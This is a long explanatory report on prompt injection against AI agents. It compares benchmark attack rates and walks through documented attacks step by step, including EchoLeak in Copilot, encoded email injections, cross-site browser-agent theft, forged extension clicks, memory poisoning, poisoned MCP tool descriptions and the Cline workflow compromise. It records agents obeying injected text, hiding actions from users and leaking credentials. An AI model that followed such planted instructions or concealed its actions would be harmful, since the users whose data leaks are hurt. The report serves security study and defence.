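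OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, helped to design the contest. NIST advises, based on the centre's own experiments, that evaluations should adapt, because testers can find other weaknesses after a developer has dealt with the known attacks. It also recommends looking at results task by task as well as overall.

### The developers' own figures

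In spring 2026, buyers comparing agents could find much more information about prompt injection testing from some companies than from others. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on its connectors to other services, using known attacks. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had used the AgentDojo benchmark.

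The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an attack success rate of zero over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8 per cent for a single attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen.

Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 also compared several companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced the main results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* described a public tracker that Gray Swan has since started. Where the table gives several attempts, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeds.

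| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
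| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.8% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

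The tracker and the benchmark may not contain the same attacks, so the 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 don't show which model is safer. On the tracker, Google's two Gemini 4 models came first and Anthropic's were close behind. Nemotron trails them by far too much for a difference in attacks to explain, and anyone can download it and build it into an agent.

OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6 Sol was much more favourable than the model's place in this table suggests. The company had trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios in a copy of the indirect injection competition, while human testers had succeeded in only a small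 share of the same scenarios. GPT-Red also got an AI agent running a working vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. In The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI calls its previous models "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell for only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early GPT-Red attack that had fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time now worked less than 10 per cent of the time. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, with attacks succeeding 20.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 1.5 per cent per attempt, or thirty times the 0.05 per cent OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct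 injections.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of attack. OpenAI also reported that Sol scored more than 97 per cent on several indirect injection benchmarks. But the contrast is what one would expect if a model learned to resist the attacker it was trained against much better than it learned to resist others. Anthropic published the less flattering comparison, and its own model did best in it, though Gray Swan built the test.

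### What a small rate means for a large product

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, at least at the companies that have worked hardest on the problem. The best evidence comes from tests that a model's maker repeated unchanged. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were released about two months apart. In the browser, the professional testers' attacks never succeeded against Opus 5 with every safeguard on, though those attacks had worked against Opus 4.5.

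Comparing the 33.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts with the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after fifteen is less reliable, because Gray Swan's tests changed in between. Anthropic noted in the system card for Sonnet 5 that it had assessed resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark.

The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but the sample is small. Even if the agent were vulnerable in 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no failures about one time in twenty. Attackers will also invent scenarios that no test includes.

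If a million people used an agent as resistant as Opus 5 was on the Gray Swan benchmark, and each agent read one strong injection in a year, about 2,000 agents (0.2 per cent) would do what the attacker wanted. If each agent read fifteen, about 20,000 would. These averages hold whether or not users' results are independent. But if attackers send each email to everyone, most emails may fool almost no agents, while an occasional one may fool a great many.

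Sending a million emails costs very little, and the sender doesn't need to know which agents will fail. Most attackers will write weaker injections than Gray Swan's contestants, and a confirmation prompt or a block on certain sites might stop some of those 2,000 agents before they did damage. But if an agent had the same failure rate and ten million users, the attacker would still have ten times as many chances.

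## Which attacks worked against browser and email agents?

An attack on a finished product usually has to get past several protections in a row, and a success rate doesn't show how it does so. One of the best-documented examples of such an attack is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats and passing the results to a language model. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when answering a question.

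The victim did nothing unusual. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a chain that begins with an ordinary message:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email's instructions seem to be meant for the employee and never mention AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
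3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the address of an image.
4. The employee's chat window tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The attack could expose the conversation so far, any file or email Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the company.

The researchers planned step 2 without knowing how Copilot's search worked. They assumed that, like many such systems, it represented each passage as a point in a mathematical space and retrieved the passages closest to the question. A short email would then come up only when someone asked about its subject, so they wrote a long one, divided it into guides to common office matters such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each part. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

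Microsoft had four relevant protections. An input classifier looked for injections, but it missed instructions addressed to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only if they were written in the usual way. It missed links with the address on a separate line, which Copilot's formatting language also allows.

The third protection allowed the chat window to load images only from approved addresses. One belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any other site, so the attacker could route the request through it. Copilot normally named the emails it had used, which might have alerted the employee, but the attacker's email told the reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

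Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January. Microsoft partly fixed the flaw by April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. It found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside email out of Copilot's answers in some situations. Excluding outside email would also stop other injections, but Copilot would miss useful messages from customers and suppliers.

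Ravia called EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use. Aim sold protection against such attacks, and Willison (2025) described EchoLeak more modestly as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak combined two techniques forecast in 2023. Willison had predicted that a stranger's email could take over an assistant, and Samoilenko that data could leak through an image address. EchoLeak was new in that a Copilot user could trigger it without knowing the email existed. Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT had worked only if the user asked about the malicious page.

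### An email that ran code in Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack by Salt Labs, a security research group. The researchers first emailed a plain prompt injection to an account connected to Manus, and Manus warned the user that the message was malicious.

Salt Labs concluded that Manus had started to follow the email and stopped only because a safety mechanism flagged the action as dangerous. So the researchers looked for an instruction that the mechanism wouldn't flag in time.

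They settled on JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript programs with only a handful of different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display the email. Decoding it ran the program on the server where Manus was working, and Manus warned the user only afterwards. Greshake and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that a filter might miss an encoded injection that the agent could read.

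Salt Labs' test showed that a stranger's email could run code in the agent's working environment. The test used a harmless program, so it didn't show how much such code could have stolen. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bounty programme, which pays people who find security problems, and say the attack no longer works. TechRadar doesn't report how long the repair took after the flaw was reported.

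### How a browser agent gets round the same-origin policy

A browser agent can often reach every site where its user is logged in. Browsers normally keep those sites apart with the same-origin policy, a 1995 rule that prevents one website from reading or changing another's data. If Anna has her bank open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's site can't read her balance. The rule also applies when one site embeds another in a frame, as a news site does with an advertisement.

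The same-origin policy restricts websites but not the person using the browser, so Anna can read her account number in one tab and type it into another. Her agent may be able to do the same. It also keeps what it reads on different sites in a single record, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) calls an interaction history.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, studied what happens when an attacker takes advantage of this. They are computer scientists at the University of Washington. In one version of their attack, a malicious advertisement steals from the page around it:

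1. Anna opens a page that contains private information and an advertisement from another site.
2. She asks her agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads both the page and the advertisement, which contains an instruction to type the summary into a form.
4. The agent fills in the form with Anna's information.
5. The form submits itself to the attacker.

The advertisement's own code never reads Anna's page, so the browser has nothing to block. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT plugins had worked similarly, with text from one source directing the agent to data in another.

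In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products by hand, including Atlas with and without agent mode, on websites they had built. The last column of the table shows what happened when the user told the agent to follow any instructions on the page.

| Product | Read an embedded frame from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request | Typed into a page on the page's instructions |
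|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |

The four products in the upper half of the table could read across sites because their makers built them to use the web much as a person does. A user who asks for a summary may want it to cover embedded content, and many tasks require information from several sites. Firefox sends the model only the main page's text, and only after the user presses a button. This is safer, but Firefox can't fill in a form.

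None of the products applied the same-origin policy to frames. The policy would have let agents read frames from the same site but not from other sites. Instead, some makers let their agents read both kinds, and the rest let them read neither.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension with permission to work on every site, so it could also run new JavaScript inside a page, including in a frame from another site. Both Claude and the Atlas agent could read passwords that the browser displayed as dots.

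Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole data across sites only with Atlas, both from the outer page to the frame and from the frame to the outer page. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access the attack needed but refused the researchers' simple injections. The researchers didn't try more sophisticated ones, so the study shows that these three products depended on the model to resist injections, but not whether stronger injections would succeed.

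OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. OpenAI has a point if the user has to tell the agent to obey the page, but its objection doesn't address the agent's access to both sites. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings, while Anthropic and Firefox hadn't replied by publication. Perplexity also declined the report, according to a later University of Washington news release.

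Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, which found Microsoft's Edge to be one of the safer products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their test pages, so other researchers can check the result. In the paper, they recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. On the project's website, they more mildly advise people to "proceed with caution", especially with Claude for Chrome.

### From hidden text to a whole computer in Comet

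Brave's August 2025 attack on Comet used hidden text on a page the user wanted summarised. It resembled Greshake and colleagues' 2023 attacks on Bing Chat. Nolan reported that Brave later found an attacker could also hide commands in an image, and that the commands took effect when the user took a screenshot.

In October LayerX, another security company, showed that a link could carry the injection in its address, so the attacker didn't need a page. A user who opened the link could lose data from services connected to Comet. Perplexity initially judged that this had no security impact, according to *Open Sesame!* in the newsletter AI Central.

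*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found that Perplexity's Comet worked on its own once a task had begun, while ChatGPT agent asked for approval of sensitive operations. Perplexity had published research on resisting injections, but the survey found no safety test results for Comet.

Researchers from the security company Zenity attacked Comet again at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. Because Comet could read and write files on the user's computer, a malicious calendar invitation gave them control of the whole machine in about five seconds. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* adds that they could also use Comet to steal every password in a user's 1Password account and change its master password. Willison warned of this kind of danger from a stranger's email in 2023, but his hypothetical attacker got only mail and customer records.

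Perplexity has since fixed the flaw that gave access to the computer's files.

### Atlas and the puzzle with wrong answers

People began attacking Atlas within days of its release. Nolan described a demonstration in which buttons on a web page secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked them. The agent's clicks looked harmless, but if the user later pasted the link into the address bar, it could lead to a fake login page. Samoilenko's 2023 attack had also used the clipboard, to get hidden instructions from a website into ChatGPT.

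In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described a more ambitious attack, which LayerX tested on six AI browsers and extensions, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two making five. After an agent solved the puzzle, the page displayed instructions to open another page and copy the contents of a text box.

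That second address redirected the agent to the victim's work account on GitHub, where programmers store code. The agent copied login credentials for other computers and sent them to the attacker. All six agents did this, and none recognised it as a violation of its rules. LayerX had placed a harmless file there for the test, but a real attacker could have redirected the agent to any site where the victim was logged in.

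LayerX attributed the result to the false setting, arguing that once an agent accepted that it was playing a game with unusual rules, it stopped applying its safety rules to what followed. This is plausible, but the gradual approach may have mattered as much as the false setting. Yang and colleagues' rewritten attacks also became more effective when the harmful request came after several reasonable steps.

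The theft resembles Greshake and colleagues' 2023 tests, in which a web page got Bing Chat to collect personal details. But Bing Chat had to persuade the user to reveal them, while the newer agents could fetch the credentials themselves.

LayerX told Mascellino's publication that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas. Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting, three smaller companies didn't respond, and Anthropic tried a fix that LayerX said had failed. LayerX recommended that agents ask for confirmation before reading anything from a logged-in account. This would have given users a chance to stop the theft, but it would add many more confirmation requests to ordinary tasks.

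In August Zenity got the Atlas agent to make private GitHub projects public. It also got Atlas to order something cheap from Amazon, then persuade Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, to exchange it for an Xbox.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude in Chrome (often called Claude for Chrome) was also open to attacks from other browser extensions. In May 2026 LayerX showed that it accepted instructions from any script running on Anthropic's claude.ai site, including scripts added by other extensions. A test extension got Claude to find a confidential file in Google Drive, share it with an outsider and delete the evidence.

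Anthropic added permission prompts, but LayerX bypassed them within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode, according to AI Central. Anthropic also limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks. Manifold Security then found a way to misuse those tasks, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*.

One attack requires the user to have installed a malicious extension that can change the claude.ai page, but the user doesn't have to ask Claude for anything. Claude's own extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it doesn't check whether a person made the click. The malicious extension can therefore forge a click with six lines of code. Claude then starts the task, which may involve reading the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar.

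A confirmation box still appears in the default mode, but not in "Act without asking" mode. The user may approve the request when the box does appear. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the user sees only what looks like a normal request from Claude.

Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day but later closed the reports as resolved. The attack still worked eight versions later, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed that the weakness remained unpatched as of 14 July.

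Constantin presented Manifold's attack as one of four July attacks with the same underlying flaw. The comparison helps show how much damage an agent with access to private accounts can do, but Manifold's attack exploits an ordinary software error instead of using injected text to mislead the model. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would still carry out the task, but a proper check on the click should fix the error.

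Iqbal and colleagues' warning about hostile plugins is the closest of the 2023 forecasts, because the user has to install the attacker's software first.

### Memory poisoning

Many agents save notes about their users and read them again in later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save something false or malicious. The attack can then outlast the conversation in which the agent read the attacker's text.

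*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests a demanding version in which the attacker can send only one email and never learns how the agent responds. The user asks the agent to deal with their mail. For the attack to succeed, the agent must save the attacker's false fact or preference, leave it out of its reply to the user, and act on it later. The researchers trained a model to write such emails against a simulated agent, rewarding the model when the agent saved the memory and didn't mention it to the user.

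The researchers prepared 108 cases with a working email system and held back 56 for the final test. The full attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of those 56 cases on OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also still worked against protections in the model, in the surrounding software and on incoming text.

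Those rates don't apply to every agent with a memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that how often such attacks succeeded and how long they lasted varied greatly with the system, the model and the attacker's goal. The OpenClaw result is still worrying because the attacker needed little access to the victim.

*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that plants an instruction in an agent's memory. The instruction stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic, and then the agent sends the private information to the attacker. The delay can make the attack harder to notice, because a user who checked the agent's work on the day the email arrived would find nothing wrong. A confirmation prompt weeks later might stop the leak, but it probably wouldn't lead the user back to the email.

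Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that an agent can cause harm by mixing memories from different sites, even without an injected instruction. They had visited test pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she liked. When they asked Comet about her near the end of their experiments, it combined details from different sites. A false page could have added an animal to the answer. More seriously, a fake bank site could leave a false telephone number in the agent's memory. The agent might recognise the site as fake during the visit but later give the user the number as the bank's own.

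Roesner suspected that the agents lost track of sources when they compressed old information to save space. A note that gives a bank's number is more dangerous if it leaves out the warning that the number came from a suspicious site.

Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind of persistence in 2023 with a test of a mock assistant's notes. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, security specialist David Kasabji says that most demonstrations still come from researchers and that attackers aren't yet using the method widely. He recommends recording where and when each memory originated and letting unverified memories expire.

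### What the patches changed

Most of the patches blocked only one method of attack. Microsoft, for example, began removing the separate-line links and embedded images from outside email, but an email without them could still make Copilot give a wrong answer. Anthropic's May patch for its Chrome extension restricted what another extension could ask Claude to do, but Malwarebytes pointed out that it didn't restrict who could ask.

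Patches can also show an attacker where to look next. Elad Meged of Novee Security reported a series of flaws in Anthropic's programming agent and learned from each fix where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe actions. In the last round, he could still extract secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he said the individual fixes were good and that Anthropic had paid him fairly. But he complained that a company that pays for each flaw separately can treat each one as closed without changing the design that produced them.

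Companies also disagreed about which flaws needed fixing. Of the five whose browser agents Zenity attacked, only Google patched every reported flaw. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the attacks, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. Google's product was also the hardest to attack. Zenity couldn't get Gemini to interfere with the user's local files, and got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble.

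Retraining a model can protect it against a wider range of injections than patching one link or filter. OpenAI retrained Atlas's model in December 2025, after the attack that made the agent send a resignation letter. Six months later, LayerX's puzzle still got Atlas to hand over credentials.

Removing a capability from an agent stops any injection that depends on it, but the maker also has to find every other way an attacker could get the same result. In November 2025 researchers showed that an interface in Perplexity's Comet browser gave access to the user's computer without asking permission, and Perplexity disabled it. Comet could still read and write local files, and in August 2026 Zenity used that access to take over a computer with a calendar invitation.

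## How do MCP servers and other connected tools let attackers in?

The attacks on Atlas, Comet and Copilot mostly used abilities the agent's maker had built in. Users can also connect an agent to tools that other people wrote, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024. By June 2026, half of developers had at least one MCP server installed, according to Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026).

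### How an agent learns what a tool does

MCP connects an application, such as the code editor Cursor, to servers, which are programs that offer tools. A server might search a mailbox or look up the weather, and it can run on the user's computer or its publisher's. The application contains a client that exchanges messages with the server.

Suppose Anna adds a weather server to her assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024) sets out an exchange like this one:

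1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server sends each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs the tool needs. Here the only tool gets the current weather, and its input is a location.
3. Anna asks about New York. The model, which has received the list, writes a tool call with the city's name.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which returns a tool result of 72°F and partly cloudy.
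5. The client passes the result to the model, which answers Anna.

The server supplies the text in steps 2 and 4, and both go into the same sequence of tokens as Anna's question. The model needs the tool's description to select the tool when it is useful, but the publisher can write anything there, including instructions that have nothing to do with the weather. Those instructions can affect the model even if it never uses the tool, as those in one ChatGPT plugin's description did in 2023.

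Attackers can also use a poisoned description to steal data through a tool's inputs. In April 2025 Willison explained this with an imaginary tool for adding two numbers. The tool had a third input for a side note, and its description contained instructions for the model to put the contents of a private file there. The attacker would receive the file even though the tool gave the user the right sum.

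### What the standard left to applications and users

The first version of Anthropic's standard had a security section in its overview, Model Context Protocol (2024), and more advice on its tools page. The table compares both with the overview as of July 2026 and the current tools page.

| Subject | At launch, November 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before a tool runs | Required in the overview, recommended on the tools page | Unchanged |
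| A server's claims about how its tools behave | No warning | Untrusted unless the server is trusted |
| Changes to a server's list of tools | The server should notify the client | The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices |
| Enforcement | Left to applications | Unchanged |

Despite the consent requirement, an application can let its agent act without asking and still follow the standard. Under the standard's rules, words such as "must" have their formal meaning only in capitals, and the overview's consent rules are in lower case. The tools page does use capitals, but only for a recommendation that a person "SHOULD always" be able to refuse a tool call.

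MCP servers are formally required to clean up the text their tools return, but a hostile server will ignore this requirement. Even an honest server that fetches email can't reliably detect an injection in a stranger's message.

A March 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), added the warning about servers' claims and introduced annotations, which are labels a server can use to indicate, for example, that a tool only reads data. Clients must distrust the labels unless they trust the server, but each client decides which servers to trust. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a revision that changed how messages travel but left human approval of tool calls as a recommendation.

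Anthropic admitted in the overview that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". That is partly unavoidable, because the publisher of a standard can't control the confirmation boxes in other companies' programs. But Anthropic could have formally required consent, which would at least have made it clear when an application broke the rules.

Anthropic took a similar position in April 2026 on a different flaw. Ox Security, which sells security products, reported that Anthropic's official MCP software would run any command in a server's configuration. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user could refuse the change. Anthropic later issued a security policy that made developers responsible for securing their code. Ox objected that Anthropic could not expect tens of thousands of developers,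 most of them not security specialists, to each find and fix a weakness in software they had good reason to trust.

### A harmless tool that changed its description

Invariant Labs, a security company based in Zurich, showed in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) how one server can take control of another server's tools. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a fact of the day.

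When the user installed the second server, its name and description were harmless. The next time it started, it sent a new description with instructions about the WhatsApp server. These told the agent to send any outgoing message to the attacker's number instead, along with the user's earlier messages, and not to tell the user that the recipient had changed. Some applications showed the user the original description but didn't report that it had changed.

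When Cursor next sent a WhatsApp message, it sent the user's chat history to the attacker. The attack didn't require Cursor to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Isolating that server from the rest of the computer would not have stopped the attack, because it consisted only of text. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the messages either, because the agent was sending from the user's own account.

Cursor asked the user to confirm, and its confirmation box technically showed the tool's inputs, as the tools page had recommended to prevent leaks. But the message appeared to be just "Hi", because a long run of spaces had pushed the chat history out of view to the right and the box had no visible scrollbar. The user could have noticed the unfamiliar phone number, though many people don't know their friends' numbers and rely on the names in their contact list.

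Two days later the researchers added a test without a malicious server. They put the injection in a WhatsApp message, which anyone who knew the user's number could have sent. Cursor read it while listing the user's chats and leaked the user's contacts.

This second attack was harder. The original wording failed, and the researchers had to make the message look like the end of a chat record. They suggested that models might give tool results less authority than tool descriptions because of training such as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. If so, a server's publisher has a better chance of taking over the agent than a stranger who sends a message. Invariant didn't report how often either attack worked, so we can't tell from these tests how large that advantage is.

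The current standard still lets a server change its list of tools over time, and the standard's tools page doesn't require an application to ask for consent again when that happens.

### A public issue and a private repository

Seven weeks later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an attacker could steal data through GitHub's official MCP server without tampering with the server itself. GitHub stores each software project in a repository. If the repository is public, anyone can post an issue there, such as a bug report.

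The researchers created an account with several private repositories and a public one for a simple game. They then posted an issue in the public repository, disguised as a suggestion to give the game's author more recognition. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues.

Claude read the issue and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories and put information from them into a public pull request, a proposed change to the game. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

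GitHub's server had worked as intended at every step. Willison pointed out that the server alone met all three of his conditions for data theft. The owner had asked about one repository, but the agent had access to all of them.

Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default, and DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking could prevent the theft. Invariant thought many users had already chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching. It recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session and sold software that could enforce that limit.

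Invariant argued that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching its server. GitHub can't stop a model from obeying instructions in an issue, but its server has a read-only mode that makes this theft harder, because it should prevent an agent from creating a pull request. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that only about 17 per cent of users turn it on. Even with read-only mode on, a hijacked agent could send the data out through a tool from another server.

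### A coding agent in an automated build

In both of those attacks, a person was using the agent. Software projects also run agents automatically through GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs in response to events in a repository. Some of these jobs publish the finished software, so they have access to the project's publishing credentials.

Cline, an AI coding assistant, provides the best-documented case from 2026. In December 2025 its maintainers added a job in which Claude sorted new issues. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how anyone with a GitHub account could use that job to take over Cline's releases:

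1. The attacker posts an issue with an injection in its title, which starts the job.
2. Claude follows the injection and installs a package that the attacker controls. Installing it runs the attacker's code.
3. The code tampers with a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions uses the same cache.
4. The publishing job loads the altered files, which send its credentials to the attacker.
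5. The attacker uses the credentials to publish a version of Cline.

Willison (2026) explained that the job copied the title directly into Claude's prompt. Claude therefore received the stranger's words as part of the maintainers' request, not as a tool result, so training it to distrust tool results would have helped little. Claude also had permission to run commands and change files, which it hardly needed for sorting issues.

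Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository and published his findings on 9 February 2026, the day he says the vulnerability ended. Cline has since removed the job. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library of software packages.

Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), written for Cline, reported that the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate personal agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a count of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline found no evidence that the incident exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's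 Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026).

The thief probably got the credential through prompt injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the flaw Khan had found, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

The dates also complicate Snyk's account. If the flaw was gone by 9 February, the thief must have used it to steal the credential before then and kept the credential. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* supports this, concluding that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan published his findings. The credential still worked on 17 February. If Cline had cancelled it in time, the thief could not have used it, however they had obtained it.

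Other companies' coding agents have had similar problems. In April 2026 Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described a demonstration attack that put a prompt injection in the title of a pull request. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's security-review agent posted its own access key as a public comment, and that the injection also worked on agents from Google and GitHub. An attacker would need no server to receive the stolen keys, because they could read them on GitHub. However, GitHub by default withholds such secrets from some jobs that outsiders' pull requests start.

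### Why separate approvals don't cover the combination

Suppose Anna connects her assistant to a server that looks up her company's customers and another that fetches web pages. No stranger can write to the customer database, so it contains no injections. The page-fetching server has no private data. She could reasonably approve either one.

When both servers are connected in one session, a web page can instruct the assistant to look up the customers and then fetch a web address that contains their details. Together, the servers meet all three of Willison's conditions, but Anna approved each one separately, and nobody asked her about the combination. If she had 20 tools, there would be 190 possible pairs, and some attacks need three tools.

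A March 2026 Model Context Protocol post made the same point, saying that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server. It cited an attack in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that could run code on the user's computer. The post attributed most of the danger to the code tool, since an agent with unrestricted access to a computer is vulnerable with or without MCP. MCP makes it easy to put such a combination together.

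Having the user approve each tool call isn't enough either, because each request shows only one step. In the GitHub attack, opening a private repository and creating a pull request were both normal actions for the agent. To recognise the theft, the user had to know that the text in the pull request came from the private repository.

Annotations could help an application keep track of what each tool can do. A server can use them to label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world, and a client should assume the worst about a tool without labels. But many servers don't provide annotations, and no MCP client displayed them in its approval requests when the post appeared. A malicious server can also label a tool read-only and use it to delete files.

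Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. In March 2026, five proposals for new or related labels were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. Labels of this kind could let an application detect when a session meets all three conditions and apply stricter rules once the agent has read something untrusted. The post still advised developers who need a guarantee against data theft to use network controls or isolate the tool.

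Standing approvals widen the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security on Claude Code with Claude Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A malicious server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow the request. The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that the permission worked as documented and that the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary. That reply is consistent, but someone who clicks "always allow" for a harmless file may not realise how much else the approval covers.

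A single server can also create the whole problem, as GitHub's did. A server that lets an agent run code comes close, because code can read private files and send them out. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), an article on a whitepaper by the security company Noma Security, reports that a quarter of MCP servers carry a code execution risk.

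### How common are malicious servers?
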